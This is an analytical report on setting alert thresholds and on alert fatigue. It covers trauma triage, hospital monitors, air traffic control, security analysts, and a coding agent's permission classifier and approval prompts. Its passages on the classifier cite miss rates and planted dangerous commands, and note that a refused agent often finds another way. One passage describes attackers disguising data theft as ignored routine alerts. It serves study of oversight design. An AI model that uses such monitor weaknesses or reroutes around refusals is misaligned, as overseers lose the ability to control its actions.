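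The first stage alone is cheaper if one miss costs more than the extra false alarms needed to avoid it. With base rate *b*, the condition is

$$R > \frac{0.085-0.004}{0.17-0.066} \times \frac{1-b}{b} \approx 0.78 \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

That is about 77 at a base rate of 1 in 100 and 780 at 1 in 1,000. Including reviews of real dangers in the cost adds exactly 1 to each figure.

The same method shows when neither option is worth using. At 1 in 1,000, reviewing nothing is best if the cost ratio is below about 5, and having a person review every command is best if it is above about 13,900. The full pipeline is best between 5 and 780, and the first stage alone is best between 780 and 13,900. Because these ranges are so wide, a rough estimate of the cost ratio may be enough to choose between the options.

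The miss rates are less certain than they look in the table. The 17% comes from only 52 commands, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two miss rates differ by only five or six commands. With a difference of three, the break-even ratio at 1 in 1,000 would be about 1,400, and with a difference of eight, it would be about 530. Anthropic collected the 52 commands from sessions in which an employee refused the command or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous commands that nobody noticed.

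The break-even also depends on the type of danger. In 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full pipeline 5.7%. With these miss rates and the same false-alarm rates, the break-even at 1 in 1,000 rises to nearly 2,100, because the second stage adds fewer misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher error rates for the same system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, so an organisation whose work looks different should measure its own. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since publishing its figures. By August 2026 the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%, though the company warns against treating that as the rate on real traffic.

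In the actual product, a flag usually leads to a retry rather than a human review. The software sends the refusal back to Claude with a reason, and Claude usually finds another way to do the task. A retry is a much smaller burden than a review, so the same harm corresponds to a higher cost ratio, which favours the first stage alone. But the software stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of harmless commands would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 commands on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The cost of a false alarm therefore depends partly on how many came before it, which a single cost ratio cannot express.

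### Where a cost ratio comes from

The most direct way to get the ratio is to price both errors in money. A five-minute review by an employee paid $60 an hour costs $5, so if a leaked password costs $5,000 to fix, the ratio is 1,000. Elkan stresses that costs can also be non-financial, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but a ratio requires both errors to be measured in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is hard when the harm and the review are measured in different units, such as patients' lives and doctors' minutes.

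It is also easy to count the same amount twice. A well-known set of German loan records comes with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan objects that these costs do not share a baseline, since refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is. Using a consistent baseline does not change the threshold in this case, and the bank should still refuse when the chance of default exceeds one in six. But if the bank counted the lost profit twice, as a cost of refusing and again as a benefit of lending, the threshold would rise to two in seven.

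Where money is a poor measure, designers can ask the people affected how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more real danger. The answer is a cost ratio. Someone who would accept 50 should want a threshold of about 2%. Designers can check this by asking the same person how likely a danger must be before they want an alert. If the person says 10%, that implies a ratio of 9, and designers need to reconcile the two answers before using them. It also matters whom they ask, because a nurse who answers the alarms and a patient who depends on them may reasonably give very different numbers.

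Past choices can also reveal a cost ratio. The Norwegian hospital that changed its rules for calling the trauma team made about ten more false calls for each additional badly injured patient it caught. If its managers knew that and thought the change worthwhile, they considered catching one more such patient worth at least that many false calls. The average number of false calls per patient caught is much lower, but it is the wrong figure to use because a threshold should depend on how many more false calls it takes to catch one more patient.

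People often choose a threshold without knowing the trade-off, or because they are short of staff. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers the case where people can process only a limited number of referred cases. A team that can review 50 cases a day should take the 50 most likely to be dangerous. If the last of those has a 4% chance of being dangerous, the team is working as though a miss were 24 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever its members believe. If they think a miss is 200 times as bad, they have an argument for hiring more reviewers.

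Regulation can change a cost ratio by deciding who pays for a loss. In Elkan's card example, a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount because the bank is liable for it. If customers bore the loss instead, the bank's cost ratio would drop and its best threshold would rise, although the fraud would do just as much harm. If a monitor's owner counts only its own costs, the threshold it sets will depend on who is liable for the harm.

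### Capping the miss rate instead

People who will not put a price on a death may still agree to a limit on how many dangers a monitor misses. American trauma systems, for example, aim for under-triage of no more than 5%. The Neyman–Pearson rule turns such a limit into a threshold by choosing the monitor with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within the limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that a cost-based threshold requires known costs and gives no explicit guarantee about the error rate, whereas the Neyman–Pearson approach is designed to provide one.

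The rule comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies to classifiers. The best rule under the cap is to escalate every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off. The likelihood ratio is how much more common a case's features are among dangerous cases than among harmless ones. At a fixed base rate, this cut-off is equivalent to a threshold on the probability of danger, so the cap implies a cost ratio even though nobody stated one.

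A cap on the miss rate can imply a very high cost ratio. At Anthropic's published rates, a manager who wants to miss at most 10% of dangerous commands has to use the first stage alone instead of the full pipeline. If one command in 100 is dangerous, that choice adds 77 false alarms for each miss avoided. If one in 100,000 is, it adds almost 78,000. The same cap implies different ratios at different base rates, so anyone setting a cap should calculate the ratio first.

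A threshold that meets an error cap in a sample can also fail to meet it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, chose the threshold that kept the error rate in the sample to 5%. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of them. To make this less likely, they keep some dangerous cases out of training and choose the threshold from those cases' scores, with a margin for chance variation in the sample.

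Guaranteeing a cap on the miss rate requires a minimum number of dangerous cases. Suppose the threshold is just below the lowest score among *n* such cases. If the true miss rate at that threshold were above 5%, the chance of all *n* scoring higher would be less than 0.95 to the power *n*. To keep that chance below 5%, *n* must be at least 59. A 1% cap would need 299 cases. Anthropic's 52 commands would therefore be too few to guarantee a 5% cap with 95% confidence, even if the classifier had caught them all. The method also assumes that future dangerous cases will resemble the ones set aside, which is doubtful when an attacker can adapt.

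The rule's main weakness is that capping misses does not limit false alarms. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, the scores of the two groups follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With that separation, capping misses at 5% means escalating 36% of harmless cases, even with the best possible threshold. If the centres were only one standard deviation apart, the figure would be 74%. Tightening the cap to 1% would then raise it to 91%, so the monitor would escalate nearly every case.

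Results on real data can be almost as poor. Tong and colleagues also analysed records from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass killings by governments. Only 60 of the 6,365 records were followed by a mass killing. With the best of three models, limiting the false alarm rate to 40% required allowing a miss rate of up to about 20%. At those limits, fewer than 2% of warnings would be followed by a mass killing.

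Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, found the same problem in data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Capping one error rate at 25% left the other well above 25%. Their classifier therefore labels only the cases with the highest and lowest scores and leaves the rest undecided. A calibration step keeps both error rates among the labeled cases within their limits, with high probability. However, the method doesn't limit the number of undecided cases, which grows as the two classes overlap more. A monitor would have to send those cases to reviewers, who could still have to decide most cases even when the method's own labels are reliable.

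## How false alarms and misses change an operator's behaviour

People change how they work with a monitor in response to its errors. After many false alarms, they may answer the next one slowly or not at all, and they may start looking for dangers themselves if the monitor has missed some. Threshold calculations usually leave out these changes and count each false alarm as a fixed loss, such as five minutes of a reviewer's time. Psychologists have studied the changes for decades, mostly by giving students or pilots a task and a monitor that interrupts it. They call the person an operator, since answering alarms is only part of the job.

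### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineering researcher at Tel Aviv University, distinguished two ways operators depend on a monitor. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, so a nurse with high compliance goes to the bedside every time the alarm rings. Reliance is the tendency to leave a task alone while no alert sounds, so a nurse with high reliance stays with other patients as long as the alarm is quiet.

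Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, set out how a rational operator would behave. When an alert sounds, the operator should consider only the monitor's precision, the share of alerts that are real. When the monitor is silent, the operator should consider only its negative predictive value, the share of silences that are safe. False alarms lower precision and should therefore reduce only compliance, while misses lower the negative predictive value and should reduce only reliance. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has reason to doubt the alarm but can still trust its silence.

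The separation is imperfect in practice because a monitor that misses more dangers also raises fewer true alerts, which slightly lowers its precision. Experimenters can avoid this by testing monitors that make only one kind of error.

### One kind of error at a time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two simultaneous tasks. The students tracked a drifting target with a joystick. They also watched a gauge, worked out its value from a needle and a bar, and compared that value with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. If the value left the range, which counted as a system failure, they had to press a key as quickly as possible. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials.

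One group worked without an aid, and the other three had one that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The aid made no errors for one group, only false alarms for another, and only misses for the last. The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%), and the experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

The table shows how the groups performed on the gauge task. Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings, separately from any leaning towards reporting a failure. Someone with no such leaning would be right about 93% of the time with a sensitivity of 3, and about 84% of the time with a sensitivity of 2.

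| Aid | Failures the aid caught | False alarms it raised | Students' sensitivity | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| False alarms only | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Misses only | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid raised false alarms were less accurate than students with no aid and took more than twice as long. They could have done as well as the unaided group by ignoring the aid, since an alarm raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. The group whose aid missed failures did not differ clearly from the unaided group in accuracy or time.

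Compliance changed as the theory predicts. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm if their aid was prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds if it was perfect. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid still reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before agreeing. Misses did not slow responses in this way. Students whose aid missed most failures responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds.

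Reliance did not change as the theory predicted. The aid that raised false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the voice alarm sounded. Yet they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials with no failure and no alarm, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Frequent alarms may distract people. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so they may damage trust in the aid as a whole. Or students may have read the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, since this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. If so, the preparation did not make them faster. Dixon and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out a single underlying trust that governs both responses.

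With only seven or eight students in each group analysed, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The experiment is also of little use for judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because sensitivity gives the two errors equal weight. A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm could accept slower responses in exchange for catching more patients. But the experiment does show that the harm from a false alarm can go beyond the seconds spent on it, because it also slows the response to later true alarms and draws attention away from other work.

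Judging from how often they agreed with the aids, the students failed to report about 7% of failures when the aid raised false alarms, and about 4% when it missed 80% of failures. They made up for the aid's misses by reading the gauge. A reviewer who sees only the cases that a monitor escalates cannot check the rest, and so cannot make up for the monitor's misses in this way.

### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

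If false alarms damage reliance only because they are easier to notice, making misses equally visible should remove the effect. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, the students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". After each answer they learned whether they had been right, so a wrong green cue was as visible as a wrong red one.

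In one comparison, green cues were right 90% of the time for all students, while red cues were right 95% of the time for some and 75% for others. Students with the more accurate red cues became more inclined to answer "no threat" after a green cue. Green cues had no measurable effect on the answers of students with the less accurate red cues. In the reverse comparison, making green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on how students responded to red cues.

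This result matches the asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found, but it does not fit the explanation that false alarms are merely more visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about a monitor makes them unwilling to rely on it when it raises no alarm. That doubt lowered scores here, as every group would have done better by following the cues blindly.

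Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, looked at the role of fear more directly. They let 72 students give up a few points for a second look at an image. Some students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points at stake were the same. In the cancer version, students whose aid was prone to false alarms often looked again, after both kinds of cue. Students with the same aid in the sorting version did so much less. People may therefore rely less on an aid partly because they are sensibly cautious when a miss sounds serious. The extra checking takes up attention, but it can also catch some of the monitor's misses.

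Other experiments have not found the asymmetry. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to reproduce an earlier finding that people use aids prone to false alarms less than aids prone to misses, even when both errors are equally noticeable. In their simulated baggage screening task, people with an aid prone to false alarms were slower to report a target, but the two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on speed or accuracy.

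Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, even found that pilots performed better in most respects when an alert made more false alarms than misses. Student pilots performed a tracking task that stood in for flying while they watched a display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve had an alert that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve had one that made four false alarms for each miss. The pilots with more false alarms detected conflicts much better, with a sensitivity of 3.38 against 1.89, and tracked more accurately. In some conditions, however, they responded about a second more slowly.

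Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and they were comparing two separate experiments. Their result may differ from Dixon's because their alerts were more informative. About 70% of the alerts in the false-alarm-prone version were true, and its silence was still useful evidence of safety. Dixon's aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, and only slightly more than half of its alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit they found would persist at much lower precision, which is common where real dangers are rare.

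### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Operators who cannot tell true alarms from false ones must decide how many to answer. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied 138 students who heard alarms while working on a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered either nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

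Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If 25% of alarms are true and the two errors are equally harmful, an operator who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who matches by responding to a random 25% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time.

Matching can do much more harm when a miss is worse than a false alarm. With a cost ratio of 9, an operator should answer any alarm that has more than a 10% chance of being real. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real. Answering all of them wastes 75 responses. An operator who answers 25 at random will miss about 19 real dangers and waste about 19 responses, which together are as bad as about 188 false alarms. The designer may have set a low threshold to avoid misses, but an operator who matches undoes much of its effect.

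The alarms in that experiment were all more reliable than those of the hypothetical monitor described earlier, only 1.8% of which are real. If reviewers responded to only that share of the monitor's alarms, they would stop fewer than two of the 90 dangerous events that reached them.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision, from 10% to 90%. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked the products of a simulated chemical plant. The students could not verify the alarms. When 70% or more of the alarms were true, most students answered nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, a response to frequent false alarms known as the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 answered some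 alarms, usually a larger share than were true, and three answered almost all.

Ignoring the alarms was reasonable. Students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so once fewer than half the alarms were true, they scored best by answering none. This also left them more time for arithmetic. Operators who are penalised equally for misses and false alarms have good reason to do the same, even if their employer considers a miss far worse.

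In the experiment, false alarms did not appear to weaken reliance. As precision fell from 50% to 10%, the students continued to leave products alone when the system was silent. This supports Meyer's original prediction only weakly, because the system's silence also became safer to trust as precision fell.

### Checking an alarm before answering it

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let people check whether an alarm was true. In their second experiment, 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether a product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds and kept them from their arithmetic task. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked almost all the alarms, and no student ignored 90% or more of them.

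As a result, students responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but to 82% when 70% were true, because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking. The extra checking left less time for arithmetic. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed an average of about 61 calculations, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where they could not check.

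The students also seem to have treated a miss as worse than acting needlessly, although the points were equal in both cases and they had no instruction to do so. When 90% of alarms were true, many students accepted a 10% risk of acting needlessly and skipped the check. When 10% were true, ignoring an alarm would have carried a 10% risk of a miss, and they checked instead.

Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment made little difference, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment affected the result, and Manzey and colleagues cite earlier research in which a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. Checking seems to protect against this effect only while operators have time to check.

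When checking an alarm is easy enough, false alarms can have little effect on whether operators respond. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill and click to another window when an alarm signalled that a cart was ready. The students answered about 97% of alarms, whichever of four aids they had. Most alarms were correct in every group, so the experiment does not show that people would keep clicking if nearly all were false.

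The students in these experiments could find out for certain whether an alarm was true. This is harder for a coding agent's user who does not understand what a command will do, however long they have to review the approval prompt.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow, and controllers can check each alert on their radar displays. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres.

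Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Either would have suggested that controllers were learning to ignore alerts. A companion analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close. It covered only five centres, so it could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect.

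Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on it to notice the danger. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found the same habit in data from the US Federal Aviation Administration. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. They did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft between airports, and none of those cases led to an operational error. A count of unanswered alerts would have made these controllers look careless, even though most of the alerts gave them no useful information.

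Allendoerfer and colleagues still recommended cutting unnecessary alerts, which they estimated at 81% to 87% of all conflict alerts. This is higher than the share of false alerts in the later study because it includes alerts that were technically correct but gave controllers no new information. The agency had requested the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The researchers warn that so many unnecessary alerts may make controllers less responsive to real ones, but their data do not show that this had happened.

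The American finding of little or no cry-wolf effect comes from skilled people who could see the traffic for themselves and whose alerts were true about half the time. Alerts elsewhere can be far less reliable. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African upper airspace to be false. The American results give little reason to expect that controllers there would still respond promptly to the two real alerts.

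## Alert fatigue in hospitals and in software work

Nurses and people who work with coding agents can receive dozens or hundreds of alerts a day, few of which need action. When they respond slowly or not at all, the cause may be alert fatigue, which is the usual diagnosis, or something unrelated to earlier alerts, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

### Four explanations for a slow response

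Desensitisation happens when a response fades through repetition, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. Rational discounting means judging, not always consciously, that an alert probably doesn't matter. Workload delays a response because the person is busy with something else. Tiredness slows people late in a shift, whether or not any alarms have sounded.

| Explanation | What makes responses worse | Likely remedy |
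|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Meeting the same alert many times | Retire old alerts or change how they look and sound |
| Rational discounting | A low chance that the alert matters | Fewer false alarms |
| Workload | Other tasks at the same moment | More staff or fewer tasks |
| Tiredness | Hours worked | Breaks and shorter shifts |

Strictly speaking, only desensitisation and discounting are alert fatigue, because only they result from earlier alerts. They are hard to tell apart because a run of false alarms both repeats a signal and gives people reason to think it means little. The best clue is how people respond to an alert that looks serious. A nurse who discounts routine alarms should still run to an alarm for a stopped heart, but a desensitised nurse may hardly notice it.

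A clean test of alert fatigue would change the number of alerts while keeping their precision, the staff's other work and the time of day the same. This is nearly impossible in a working hospital, so most of the evidence comes from records and video in which several of these factors change together.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

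Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six important heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth could set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not time anyone's response, so their figures do not support any one of the four explanations over the others. Staff would have reason to discount alarms with such low precision, and so many alarms could desensitise or overload anyone. Drew and colleagues also describe a 2010 death at another hospital, where a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded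 that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Not hearing an alarm seems more like desensitisation than a decision to ignore it, though people can also hear an alarm, dismiss it and later forget it.

### Response times in a children's hospital

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports the kind of measurement that Drew's study lacked. The researchers filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 12.9% of vital-sign alarms were actionable in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward.

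The researchers then timed how long a nurse took to enter or look in after each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
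|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times increased across the whole range. On the ward, the median barely changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took far longer. The groups with 80 or more earlier alarms are small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so their exact response times are unreliable.

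Desensitisation, discounting and workload could each produce this pattern. Nurses have good reason to discount the next alarm from a monitor that keeps sounding, because it may have a loose sensor. The text messages on nurses' phones gave only a room number and the word "monitor", so a child's recent alarms may have been one of the few clues to whether the next one mattered. Alternatively, the nurse may have been busy elsewhere; Bonafide and colleagues say they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because a count of alarms over the previous two hours does not automatically rise as a shift goes on.

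Bonafide's group then ran a larger study on one ward, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. This time the group adjusted for several factors at once, and non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The earlier association may have come from workload or differences between patients. But the larger study did not include intensive care, where the association had been clearest.

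Several other things did affect how fast nurses came. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it was 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses also came in about half the time if one of the child's earlier alarms had needed intervention (5.5 minutes against 10.7). Both results fit discounting, since these alarms were more likely to matter. Nurses came more slowly when relatives were in the room (11.7 minutes against 6.3), which also fits discounting if nurses expected a parent to call for help.

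Workload probably mattered too. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two, although a nurse with one patient is also likely to be nearer and to have a sicker child. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* also reports that responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift. Tiredness could explain this, but nurses have also heard more alarms by then.

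Nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses in 8.8. Years of alarms may have made the experienced nurses less responsive, an effect that a two-hour count of alarms would not detect. They may equally well have learned which alarms can wait.

The strongest evidence against general desensitisation is that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. There were at most 50 of these alarms, so a single hour-long wait would have pushed the average above a minute. The hospital concludes that its nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) likewise found that nurses used what they knew about the patient and the situation to decide how to respond, and that they considered intervention necessary in 7% of observed responses.

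A slow response to an alarm can also be the right one. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) covers 5,967 critical alarms from ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit. Nurses who were outside the room came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. But half the alarms for low blood oxygen lasted 10 seconds or less, and half of those for a slow heartbeat lasted 6 seconds or less, so the problem had often passed before a nurse could have arrived.

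The Dutch nurses were more likely to come if an alarm continued, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. Most of them said they looked at a handheld device and considered the infant's history before deciding whether to go. Response times therefore include time that nurses spend waiting to see whether the alarm will stop, and a hospital should not count that time as fatigue.

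### Emergency departments in Sweden

An emergency department is noisier than a children's ward and its patients are less predictable, so alert fatigue might be worse there. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish departments over two months. About 85% were technical, usually because a sensor had lost its signal. At the two larger departments, there were 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour.

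Staff confirmed the median high-severity alarm in 11 seconds, and 128 more alarms an hour added one second. The median for low-severity alarms was 132 seconds, and fewer than five more alarms an hour added a second. At those rates, 250 more alarms an hour, roughly the difference between 5 a.m. and the afternoon across the three departments, would add two seconds to a high-severity response and 52 seconds to a low-severity one. Staff seem to have let less serious alarms wait while still responding quickly to serious ones, which is consistent with discounting but also with giving urgent work priority on a busy afternoon.

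The difference between the Swedish and Philadelphia response times is smaller than the figures of 11 seconds and 10 minutes suggest. Bonafide and colleagues timed only alarms that sounded in rooms without a clinician, while the Swedish figures include alarms that sounded with staff at the bedside. The Swedish monitors also required staff to confirm high-severity alarms by hand, and pressing a button takes less time than assessing a patient. A median can also hide the longest delays, as it did on the Philadelphia ward.

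Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard. Staffing rose and fell with the number of alarms, so extra nurses may have offset some of the effect of more alarms. The study compares busy hours with quiet ones, so it would not detect desensitisation from years of alarms, which would slow a nurse in both.

In interviews with 20 staff, several described ignoring alarms, and one nurse mentioned the boy who cried wolf. Others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious alarms, and the timings support this. A doctor suggested a cause not covered by the four explanations. When the patient's own nurse is away, other staff may each assume that someone else is responsible for the alarm. Naming a person responsible for each alarm might solve this problem, which would persist even with fewer false alarms.

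### Reminders that doctors dismiss

Electronic patient records also interrupt doctors with drug warnings and reminders about vaccines or tests. Because the records log every alert and every click, researchers can follow the same clinician for years. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used such logs in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* to compare two explanations for alert fatigue. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, each of whom typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

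If desensitisation were the main cause, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder at first and then less over time. The study had enough data to test this for six new reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a drop, and patients seen late in the season had often already had that vaccine elsewhere.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, which is evidence against general workload as the cause of alert fatigue. But acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Repeats usually contain no new information. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder dismissed its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time.

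This is the best attempt to separate the explanations using hospital or clinic data. It points towards discounting and the difficulty of sorting several messages at once, but does not rule out the other explanations. Yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was during a particular visit, and clinicians who had already seen thousands of reminders may have become desensitised to all reminders, including new ones. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation could explain the fall, but doctors may also have run out of patients they considered suitable.

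*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a more recent study, describes the same mixture. Clinicians blamed poor timing, irrelevance and lack of time. One doctor dismissed alerts that appeared on opening a patient's record because they interrupted a specific task. Another participant said that the hospital's alerts were not useful enough to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there". This participant discounted alerts without feeling worn down by them, which a questionnaire about fatigue would miss.

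*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a research review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects, and four reported a mixture. In some hospitals, staff had turned the alarms off.

### Security analysts

Workload alone can leave alerts unanswered, even when the people reading them have not become desensitised. Companies employ analysts to read alerts about possible computer intrusions. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security company, in which teams of these analysts received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them, or about 3,000.

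The teams also considered 83% of the alerts false. Real attacks account for less than the remaining 17%, because an alert can correctly report something unusual that turns out to be harmless. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), only about 0.01% of daily alerts measured at one large operation were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a team with 4,484 alerts a day would see one linked to an attack roughly every two days.

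Analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that have an innocent local explanation, such as a nightly backup that resembles data theft. This is rational, and it saves time for more suspicious cases. But unlike a failing heart, an attacker who knows which alerts analysts ignore can deliberately imitate them, for example by making data theft look like the nightly backup.

Security researchers don't always separate overload from fatigue. In the alert-screening survey, alert fatigue emerges when, for example, the share of alerts that nobody decides on exceeds what a site can tolerate. Under that definition, a team that is too small has alert fatigue even if its analysts give full attention to every alert they open.

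### Approval prompts for coding agents

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The rate could also be appropriate, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. Similarly, most of the alerts that air traffic controllers left unanswered needed no response. An approval rate can't show whether users are careless without a count of the dangerous commands they approved.

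In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

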